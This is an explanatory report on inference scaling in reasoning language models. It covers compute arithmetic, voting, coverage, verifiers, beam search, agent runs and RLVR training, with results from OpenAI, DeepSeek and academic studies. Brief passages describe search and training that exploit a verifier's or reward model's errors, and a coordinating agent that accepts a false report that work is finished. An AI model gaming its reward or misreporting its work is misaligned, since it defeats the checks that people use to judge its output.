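# Inference scaling in reasoning models: what it does for AI capability, science, national security and safety

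## What are reasoning models and inference scaling?

A reasoning model is a large language model (LLM) trained to write out extended working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Asked how many primes lie below 50, an ordinary language model may reply with a number at once, while a reasoning model first lists the candidates, crosses out the multiples, goes back to remove a 39 it missed, and then answers 15. Raschka (2026) explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that "reasoning" in this field means only that the model produces intermediate text that works through the task step by step, and cautions against taking the word literally.

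The extra writing takes computation. Inference means running a trained model, and inference compute (called "test-time compute" in many papers) is the computation the model uses while working on a task. Inference scaling means improving performance by using more inference compute on each task. Since late 2024, developers have used it alongside the older method of putting more computation into training.

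### Paying once and paying every time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often short words or fragments of longer ones. Its parameters are billions or even trillions of numbers used to calculate, from the text so far, a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model generates all its text this way, including its chain of thought.

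Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, divides a model's life into three stages. In pre-training, developers adjust the parameters until the model predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. In post-training they refine the result, often by reinforcement learning, where the model makes attempts and a reward strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Deployment is the stage at which people put the model to work. Pre-training and post-training together make up the training compute, and the developer pays for that once. Inference compute falls due again with every task. A developer can spread the cost of training over as many users as it can find, but, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out, it cannot do the same with inference, since each further answer uses further compute. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends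 in AI.)

Inference scaling means using more compute on each task, as opposed to using it to run more copies of a model. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* gives an example of the second use, in which a company doubles its inference compute, runs twice as many copies of the same model and gets twice the output, though each copy is no better than before. The two uses compete for the same chips. Ord calculates that if each task takes 100 times the compute, a company can serve only a hundredth as many copies at once.

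### The arithmetic

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A model uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition (Epoch AI, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026). Active parameters are the ones used to process a given token, and many recent models send each token through only part of the network. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), has about a trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token.

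The rule goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who also gave its counterpart for training. Training needs the same 2 FLOP to run each token forward through the model, and then roughly twice as much again to run backward and work out how each parameter should change. That makes 6. For a model with N active parameters:

- handling T tokens at inference costs about 2 × N × T FLOP;
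- training on D tokens costs about 6 × N × D FLOP.

A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so writing 100,000 tokens (about the length of a novel) on one hard problem takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A large training run might use 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for about five billion such answers.

If a hundred million people each asked for one such answer a day, the company would reach five billion answers, and match the compute of its whole training run, in fifty days. The two formulas imply that inference overtakes training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, observed before any reasoning models were on the market that a model's lifetime inference often uses far more compute than its training.

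The example leaves out attention, the operation by which each new token draws on all the tokens before it. The computation it requires grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because they worked mostly with texts of 1,024 tokens. By their formula, attention takes as much computation as the parameters do when the number of tokens in the text is twelve times the model's width, which is the number of values that represent each token inside the network. For 100,000 tokens, that width is about 8,300, which is in the range of large models, so the computation for the answer might be closer to double the figure above. Newer designs handle attention differently, and the estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude (a factor of ten).

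FLOP counts are also a poor guide to waiting time. A model reads all the tokens of a question in parallel, but it writes its answer one token at a time, and at every step the chip has to fetch the parameters and a store of the earlier text from memory. In Epoch AI's model of the process, the chip's arithmetic speed limits reading, while the speed of fetching data from memory limits writing. This is why a model takes longer to write a long chain of thought than to read an equally long question.

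### From poker to o1

Programs that compute longer before they act existed before language models. Noam Brown, in *RL for LLMs*, a 2026 Stanford lecture, traces the idea to the poker programs he worked on at Carnegie Mellon University before he joined OpenAI. Research groups played their programs against one another each year, and the event became a competition to build bigger models. In 2015 his group's program, Claudico, played 80,000 hands against four leading professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). The group then added search to its next program, Libratus, which worked out the consequences of its options during play from the position it had reached. Libratus beat its human opponents in 2017. Go offers a cleaner comparison, because researchers could run the same trained network with and without search. AlphaGo Zero,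 which DeepMind published in 2017, was superhuman with search and fell well short of that without it.

Villalobos and Atkinson measured how much inference compute it takes to replace training compute. They had agents of different sizes play the board game Hex and varied how many positions each agent examined per move. Among weak players, about 40 times more search made up for ten times less training. Close to perfect play, neither kind of compute could substitute for the other.

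A board game has fixed rules, so a program can work out what follows from a move. Ordinary text has no such rules, so it was unclear what a language model should search through. The first partial solution came in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that models did better on multi-step problems if the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps. Another was to ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. This raised the score of Google's Minerva on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 33.6% to 50.3%. Brown notes that this gain levels off before 100 attempts.

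OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. The model didn't need a prompt to elicit a chain of thought, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to produce and refine one. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time spent on each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. OpenAI kept most details of o1 private, but *o1 a technical primer* offers an outside interpretation that links it to the game programs. It suggests that o1 runs no explicit search algorithm, but that training made it better at an implicit search inside the chain of thought, where it can start on one approach, abandon it and start on another.

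The secrecy mattered less after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, about four months after o1, with open weights and a published training recipe built on rewards that a program can check. Reasoning has since become a standard part of new models, and users can often choose how much the model does. When OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026, Raschka counted three sizes, each with roughly five or six effort settings. A higher setting lets the model do more work before it answers. According to Brown, o1 worked for seconds and its successor, o3, for minutes. The OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours, and scaffolds (software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts) now let models work for days or weeks.

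### How to read a logarithmic compute axis

Results on inference scaling usually come as a chart with the score on the vertical axis and compute on the horizontal one. The horizontal axis is nearly always logarithmic, so that each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor, commonly ten. Suppose a model scores 40% at a cost of $1 per task, 50% at $10, 60% at $100 and 70% at $1,000. On a logarithmic axis these four points form a straight line, with

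score = 40 + 10 × log₁₀(dollars per task).

Going from 40% to 50% cost $9 more per task, while going from 60% to 70% cost $900 more. The logarithmic axis makes this look like steady progress. On an ordinary axis, the same points would rise steeply at the left and then run almost flat.

People are used to charts with the logarithmic scale on the vertical axis, such as plots of Moore's law, the growth in the number of transistors on a chip. On those charts, a straight line understates how fast things are growing. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that when the logarithmic scale is on the horizontal axis, a straight line makes the result look better than it is. The line also can't stay straight forever, because no score can exceed 100%. The full curve is S-shaped and tends to look straight between about 20% and 80%.

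When a new model's curve lies to the left of an old one's, the new model needs less inference compute to reach each score, by a constant factor. Forethought regards a steeper slope or a higher ceiling as a more impressive improvement. Either comparison needs curves that overlap. When OpenAI presented o3's results on the ARC-AGI puzzles in December 2024, o3 scored far higher than o1, but even its lower-compute version had used more than ten times the inference compute of the lowest-compute o1 run, and its higher-compute version had used more than a thousand times as much. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell from that chart how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from more inference compute.

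Such charts also go out of date. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. If that holds, waiting about a year to a year and a half would improve results at the same cost by about as much as one tenfold step along the axis does today.

### The time horizon

Benchmark scores are hard to compare across tests, and they stop being informative once models approach 100%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed another measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons at 80% success.

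The procedure, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets it out, begins with people who know the field and who do the tasks against the clock. Each model then attempts each task around eight times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of the human time rises. One way to write it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time for the task, b says how steeply success drops off, and h is the 50% horizon: put t = h and the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter. With b = 1 it would be a quarter of h.

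*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. This doesn't mean that o3 works for 110 minutes, or that it can do half of all tasks that take a person that long. The tasks tested are mostly software and research problems. METR (2026) found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. It also estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about 2 minutes for making coffee in the real world. The error bars have historically been a factor of two in each direction, and they are wider for recent models because those models solve most of the available tasks.

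The trend has been easier to establish than any single value. METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities in that update as increasingly hard to measure.

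### Capability that depends on spending

When models answered immediately, a single score described a model fairly well, and all its users got similar results. Now the results depend partly on how much compute the user pays for. Ord observes that a user can put 1,000 times more compute into a hard mathematics problem than into a simple question, whereas ten times more pre-training makes every answer more expensive, including easy ones. Users with more money can therefore get more capable AI out of the same model, and by late 2025 OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the versions that used the most inference compute. Anyone who tests a model also has to choose a compute budget. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit on an agent's compute changes how hard a task it can solve, and even how fast the leading models seem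 to be improving. For this reason, Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* calls for evaluators to publish curves of performance against compute. However, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget, and that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times more inference compute to make up the difference.

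## In what ways can a model spend more compute on one problem?

A user who picks a higher effort setting gets a longer chain of thought. The same compute could instead run a hundred separate attempts, or a second model that checks the work along the way. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's possible responses to a question as a tree. It branches at every step because the model could continue its text with many different tokens, and each finished answer is the tip of a branch. Extra compute can lengthen one path, complete many paths and compare their answers, or compare unfinished paths and drop the weak ones. Long agent runs and teams of agents build on these methods, and many systems combine them.

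### One longer chain of thought

The simplest method is to let the model write for longer. It can use the extra tokens to break the problem into parts, check a result or abandon a mistaken approach. Reasoning models learn to do this in training, but software can also force a model to write more by blocking the token that would end the answer and adding a phrase that prompts the model to continue.

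Writing a longer chain of thought is simple to implement but slow. The model generates tokens one at a time, so a chain ten times as long takes at least ten times as much time and money. The answer also depends on a single line of reasoning. If the model misreads the question in its first paragraph, it can recover only by correcting itself later.

Self-correction can also introduce errors. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained Google's PaLM 2 to revise its own answers to MATH problems, using examples in which up to four wrong answers came before a right one. Accuracy rose with each revision, even beyond the fourth. But the model had been trained only to revise wrong answers, and when it revised a right answer, it produced a wrong one about 38% of the time. Snell and colleagues therefore kept every version and chose among them afterwards.

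A long chain of thought can also reach the token limit before the model finishes. Hariri and colleagues limited gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 81,920 tokens per attempt on competition mathematics. The model hit the limit in 16% of attempts at high effort and in none at low effort.

### Many attempts and a vote

Because the software draws tokens at random, a model that gets the same question twice will usually work through it differently. One can therefore run many attempts and take the most common final answer. The attempts are independent, so with enough chips they can run at the same time. The user waits only for the longest attempt but pays for all of them. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025), the open model Qwen3-32B made eight attempts per question. The longest attempt averaged about 19,000 tokens,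 and the eight together came to about 90,000.

Voting works well when the wrong attempts give different answers. If the right answer turns up in 30% of attempts and no wrong answer in more than 5%, the right one will win nearly every time once there are enough votes. But suppose the right answer turns up 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, perhaps because the question is misleading. With 100 attempts, the right answer wins the vote a little over a quarter of the time. With 1,000, it wins about 4% of the time, even though about 400 of the attempts are right. In this case, extra compute makes the system more likely to choose the wrong answer.

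Voting also works only when separate attempts can produce exactly the same answer, as they can when the answer is an integer. Two essays or two long programs will almost never match. Where voting does apply, a stopping rule can save some of the compute. Adaptive-Consistency, one of the rules that Hariri and colleagues describe, stops sampling once the leading answer is unlikely to lose its lead.

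### Coverage

How likely is it that a right answer turns up at all? Let p be the chance that one attempt is right. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one is right, known as coverage or pass@k, is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a probability p = 1% of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is right is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 attempts, it is about 99%. Given enough attempts, even a model that usually fails will almost certainly produce a right answer, as long as p is above zero.

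For a single problem this curve climbs steeply, but published curves for whole benchmarks climb slowly and smoothly. The reason is that a benchmark mixes problems of very different difficulty. Take a test with five equal groups of problems, each group ten times harder for the model than the one before:

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
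| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| **Average** | **11%** | **29%** | **49%** | **69%** | **88%** |

Each group goes from about 5% to 99% while the number of attempts grows a hundredfold. The average rises by only 18 to 20 points for each tenfold increase in attempts, because at any one stage most groups are either already solved or still too hard to solve with that many attempts. Plotted against attempts on a logarithmic axis, the average forms a nearly straight line. Putting the average success rate into the formula overestimates coverage. If every problem had an 11% chance of being solved on each attempt, coverage after ten attempts would be 69%, but the mixed test reaches only 29%.

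On real tests, a model's success rate varies widely from question to question. Hariri and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b attempt 3,600 graduate-level questions 80 times each at high reasoning effort. It failed 650 of them on every attempt and solved 341 on every attempt.

Pass@k was already a common measure of how well models write code when *Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) used coverage to study how many more problems a model can solve with repeated attempts, drawing up to 10,000 per problem on sets of mathematics and programming problems. Between one attempt and 10,000, coverage on programming contests rose from 0.02% to 7.1% for Google's small Gemma-2B, and coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% to 57% for the even smaller Pythia-160M. But no Pythia model of any size solved a single contest problem in 10,000 attempts. For most models and tasks, coverage c after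 k attempts closely followed the curve c ≈ exp(akᵇ), where a and b are numbers fitted to the data. The fit was poor for one model on formal proofs.

Coverage can overstate ability because it credits lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing reaches 94% coverage in ten tries per question. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B's chains of thought that ended in correct answers to grade-school problems, and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. That is reassuring about Llama-3-8B, but it is little evidence about Pythia-160M, and some of that model's 57% coverage may well be luck.

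### A verifier that chooses

Higher coverage improves performance only if a verifier, meaning anything that checks candidate answers, can pick out the right attempt. A proof checker does this almost perfectly, and unit tests do it fairly well. A reward model, which is trained to score answers, can only estimate which ones are right.

The gain from a good verifier can be very large. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt per issue. Brown and colleagues raised this to 56% by making 250 attempts per issue and using the benchmark's tests to pick the winner. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. At 2024 prices, each attempt cost $0.0072, so 250 cost $1.80 per issue. Five attempts cost under four cents per issue and solved 29.6%, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same scaffold cost 17 cents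 and solved 26.7%. All the figures for repeated attempts assume that the fix can be chosen using the benchmark's own scoring tests, and a developer with a new bug often has no such tests.

The same method stalled without tests to identify correct answers. Llama-3-8B's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000, but the best result from voting or a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. Voting can't pick out a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model couldn't either.

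Newer models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. Hariri and colleagues ran 20 model setups on 120 competition problems, with 80 attempts at each problem. The most accurate model with a single attempt, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, was right 75.6% of the time. Its coverage over 80 attempts was 91.7%, but a vote among them scored only 78.3%, so 80 times the compute added less than three points. When they instead chose the attempt with the highest average token probability according to the model, the score was 65.8%, lower than with a single attempt. On 186 newer problems, another model graded each attempt without seeing the reference answer, and selection by those grades scored between 8 and 16 points below coverage. Hariri and colleagues released 1,403,520 attempts from their experiments, so anyone can test a new selection rule on them without generating new ones.

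A verifier's errors limit the benefit of extra attempts. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 500 attempts, it will accept about 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so a random choice among these is right about a third of the time. Out of 50,000, it will accept about 500 right answers and 990 wrong ones, and the odds are about the same. If the verifier instead scores answers and the system picks the one with the highest score, more attempts can do harm, because the system has more chances to find a wrong answer that the verifier badly overrates.

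Unit tests sometimes accept incorrect code and reject correct code. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave different results when rerun on the same code. For 35 of 122 programming-contest problems, the tests rejected solutions listed as correct.

Checking answers also takes compute, which is left out when methods are compared by number of attempts. A reward model has to process every candidate answer. A method that compares every pair needs 3,160 comparisons for 80 candidates, and that number grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates.

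### Search over partial solutions

A verifier that can judge unfinished work could save the compute otherwise used to finish bad attempts. Snell and colleagues trained such a verifier, called a process reward model, to score each step of a solution. For training data, they had PaLM 2 complete solutions many times from a given step and recorded how often it reached the right answer. The score therefore estimates the chance that a solution will reach the right answer from that step.

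They then used the scores in a beam search. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, it goes like this:

1. The model writes 16 candidate first steps.
2. The verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best 4.
3. The model continues each of the 4 in 4 different ways, which makes 16 candidates again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the solutions are complete, or for at most 40 rounds.

Each round of the search has to wait for the previous round's scores. The search also fails if it prunes every path that leads to a right answer, however much compute it uses afterward. Hariri and colleagues note that pruning is safe only if a failed check proves that no continuation can succeed, and learned scores rarely provide such proof.

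In Snell and colleagues' experiments, beam search beat independent attempts on small compute budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budgets grew, and it often ended up doing worse. The search had begun to exploit the verifier's mistakes, producing some solutions that ended in repetitive, uninformative steps and others that were only one or two steps long. On easy problems, more search made the results worse. A stronger version, which looked several steps ahead before scoring, generally did worst of all for the same compute.

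Agarwal and colleagues tested a less compute-intensive kind of beam search, which keeps the continuations to which the model assigns the highest probability and needs no separate verifier. Widening the beam left accuracy flat or reduced it. Qwen3-235B, which is not a reasoning model, solved 33% of the 2024 AIME problems this way and 83% with a vote among eight attempts. These results are evidence against using a model's own probabilities as a guide to correctness, but they don't show how well beam search would work with current models and a good step-by-step verifier.

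### Long agent runs

In all of these methods, the model works from the question alone, but an agent can also take actions. It writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This gives the model information it could not have worked out by reasoning for longer, such as the contents of a file or the output of a failed test. In the SWE-bench experiment, each of the 250 attempts was a full run of this kind, in which the model looked through the code and edited it.

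The compute a run uses grows faster than its length. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the text is 200,000 tokens long after 200 steps, but the model draws on all the earlier text at every step, which adds up to about 20 million tokens. Software can store the results of processing earlier text, which greatly reduces the compute needed but doesn't eliminate it. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in very long runs the scaffold has the model summarise its work so far, drops the old text and continues from the summary. In this example, a 2,000-token summary every 50 steps would reduce the 20 million tokens to about 5.5 million.

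The summary is also a weak point. If it leaves out that a fix has already failed, the agent may try it again, and if it records a guess as a fact, later steps will build on that guess. Errors also add up over a long run. If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake that the agent never catches, a run of 100 steps has a 37% chance of containing no such mistakes, and a run of 500 steps has less than a 1% chance. Agents that run for days therefore depend on catching their own errors, usually by running tests. How long a run takes also depends on the tools, since a ten-minute test suite delays a fast model as much as a slow one.

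### Several agents in parallel

Several agents can each try the whole task. This increases coverage, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, but still requires a way to choose among the results. Alternatively, one agent can divide the task among the others and assemble their results. Because each agent has its own context window, together they can take in more material than any one of them could.

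Dividing a task among agents saves time only on the parts that can be done in parallel. If 30% of a task has to happen in sequence, ten agents finish it 1 / (0.3 + 0.7/10) ≈ 2.7 times as fast as one, and no number of agents could finish it more than about 3.3 times as fast. Using more agents usually costs more in total, because every agent has to read the background and the agents have to read one another's reports. Agents may also make incompatible changes, or the coordinating agent may accept a false report that a part is finished. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts, and a trap question that leads a majority vote to the wrong answer can also mislead a team.

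### Fitting the method to the problem

Matching the method to the problem might make better use of compute. Snell and colleagues tested this on 500 MATH problems, which they sorted into five groups, from easiest to hardest, by how often PaLM 2 solved them. Repeatedly revising one answer worked best on the easy groups. A mixture of revisions and fresh starts worked better on harder problems, presumably because the first approach was more often wrong. Search guided by the verifier helped in the third and fourth groups, and hardly anything helped in the fifth. By using the best mixture for each group, they could beat independent attempts with a quarter of the compute, for instance with 64 attempts instead of 256.

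That saving doesn't count the compute used to estimate how hard each problem was. Snell and colleagues had the model attempt each problem 2,048 times, eight times the 256 attempts they were trying to reduce. They acknowledged this and left estimates that take less compute to later work. They also compared PaLM 2, given extra inference compute, with a model about 14 times larger, keeping total FLOP equal. The smaller model often did better on easy and medium problems. Using the compute for pre-training worked better on the hardest problems, and on hard problems in general when a model had many questions to answer over its lifetime.

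Snell (2026), in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, adds two drawbacks of inference compute to this comparison. Users have to wait for answers, and the model starts afresh with every prompt, so it may do much of the same work ten times to answer ten questions about one document. One of his remedies, "sleep-time compute", has the model work through the material before users ask their questions.

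Agarwal and colleagues found that the best method depended on the model and the budget but, contrary to Snell and colleagues, not on how hard the problem was. They generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models, six of them reasoning models, on three sets of AIME problems and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They compared beam search with votes among all attempts, only the shortest attempts and only the longest. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the savings in the earlier work came from choosing between revisions, fresh starts and search with a trained verifier, and Agarwal and colleagues tested neither revisions nor a verifier.

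The individual scores show that "no method was best everywhere" is also a modest finding. With eight attempts per question, another method beat the full vote in only seven of the 32 combinations of model and question set, and never by more than three questions. Two of the AIME sets have 15 problems each, so one problem moves the score by almost seven percentage points. When compute is plentiful, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the full vote for every model they tested.

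The models differ more when compute is scarce. With DeepSeek's R1, shorter attempts were more often right than longer ones on both easy and hard problems, so one can start eight attempts and accept the first to finish. This gave R1 86.7% on the 2024 AIME, one problem better than the 83.3% from the full vote. With Qwen3-32B, the attempts that finished first on hard problems had often stopped too early, and the same method reduced its score from 90% to 40%. For models of that kind, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a single ordinary attempt when the compute budget is small.

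## How does training teach a model to make use of longer reasoning?

Extra compute does little for a model that hasn't learned to use it. In DeepSeek's tests on the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems with one attempt each and 13.4% with a vote among 64 attempts. DeepSeek's own R1, which could notice a mistake and go back within an attempt, solved 79.8% with one attempt each. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained the model.

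### The training loop

The method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs a large set of problems whose answers a program can check. It repeats one loop:

1. The model attempts a problem several times.
2. A program checks the final answers and scores each attempt.
3. An update to the parameters makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

DeepSeek first ran this loop on a base model, which had only been through pre-training, and named the result R1-Zero. Each update used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, so the 10,400 updates took about 5.3 million attempts. For mathematics, the program compared the final answer with a reference answer, and for code it ran test cases. DeepSeek left out proofs because it couldn't check them reliably. It also avoided reward models for these problems, since a model in long training learns to exploit their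 errors. As Raschka points out, the chain of thought itself earns no score. The reward depends only on the final answer and correct formatting.

The update therefore has no information about which of an attempt's thousands of tokens helped. It applies a single number, the advantage, to the whole attempt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

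where the group is all the attempts at the same problem. Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right attempt gets 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update then makes the text of the right attempts more likely, including any useless steps in them. Over millions of attempts, useful steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so on balance they gain.

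A rare success counts for more than a common one. If 1 of 8 attempts is right, it gets +2.65, but if 7 of 8 are right, each of them gets only +0.38. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The loop works best on problems that the model solves some of the time. It also takes a lot of compute, because a chain of thousands of tokens yields one score, and Ord estimates that performance rises slowly with the compute used for this training.

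### What changed in R1-Zero

R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers grew steadily longer even though the reward did not favour length. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek raised the limit on each attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

The chains of thought also changed in kind, with R1-Zero increasingly checking its work and trying other approaches. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after 8,000. These counts are weak evidence by themselves, because a longer answer contains more of most words and a model can write "wait" without checking anything useful. The accuracy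 figures are stronger evidence. R1-Zero soon reached 90% to 95% on the easier levels of MATH, and it climbed from about 55% to 90% on the hardest level over the course of training.

Training can favour longer answers even when the reward ignores length. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to models being better at checking answers than at producing them, which lets them gain from a longer chain. Suppose a model guesses right 10% of the time and always recognises a right answer. If it makes 20 independent guesses within the same chain, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%. If it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, the extra 19 guesses wouldn't improve its chances.

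Setlur and colleagues tested this by training Llama3.2-3B on two tasks. In the Countdown game, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the model could check an equation far more easily than find one. Its answers grew longer in training, and its accuracy rose as they raised the limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens. When multiplying long numbers, the model rarely checked its work, and its accuracy levelled off. Longer answers did help after they fine-tuned the model on worked multiplications that included checks and repeated the training. They also found the updates against failed attempts essential, because these shift probability from short failures towards longer attempts with one more check.

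R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand examples in a conversational style, then ran RLVR with an added reward for sticking to one language. It then fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 examples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning problems with correct answers the model had produced itself. Some researchers think training a model on its own outputs, when those took a lot of compute to produce, could speed up AI progress. A last round of reinforcement learning included rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The friendly first-person tone of R1's chain of thought comes largely from the conversational examples, and DeepSeek warns that it may lead users to trust the model more than they should. DeepSeek estimates that all this cost $294,000 in chip rental, not counting the base model.

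### Low, medium and high effort

R1 adjusts the length of its reasoning to the problem. It wrote fewer than 100 tokens for 1 + 1, under 7,000 for simple competition problems and over 18,000 for the hardest. An effort setting also lets the user make the reasoning longer or shorter overall. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, this setting is a short line of text in the prompt, and the model has to learn during training how long to reason for each setting.

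Developers rarely publish how they train their commercial models to follow an effort setting, but the RLVR loop needs only a small change. The software can put the setting in each training prompt and subtract a penalty for length from the reward, with a higher penalty per token for low effort than for high effort. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, a quick approach takes 2,000 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time, and a thorough one takes 15,000 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time. With a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, the average reward is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for the quick approach and 0.9 − 0.75 = 0.15 for the thorough one. With a penalty of 0.002, the averages are about 0.60 and 0.87. The model therefore learns to be brief at low effort and thorough at high effort. A developer can also use a different token limit for each setting, or fine-tune the model on short and long answers labelled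 by setting.

A setting trained this way changes the average length of the reasoning but doesn't cap it, so users and evaluators still need a token budget. Some settings also change how the model does the work. According to Raschka, the Ultra setting of GPT-5.6 Sol uses about as much effort as the Max setting but finishes faster by using four subagents.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

RLVR makes right answers more likely, but the base model may have been able to find the same answers with enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving base models and their trained versions up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models won with one attempt. Somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and overtook them. The table follows one model, Qwen2.5-7B,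 through its training, with scores on 821 competition problems that it did not train on:

| Updates | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's higher count. Yue and colleagues removed problems that the base model could guess without working, then read the chains of thought for the hardest remaining ones. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six.

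They conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. This may be because the model learns from its own attempts, so if it never produces a right answer, there is nothing to reinforce. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's chains of thought, doesn't have this limit. A 7B model distilled from R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested.

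The range does not always narrow. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms on the same 821 problems, three scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts, with 69.2% or 69.7%. The results showed a clear loss only with longer training.

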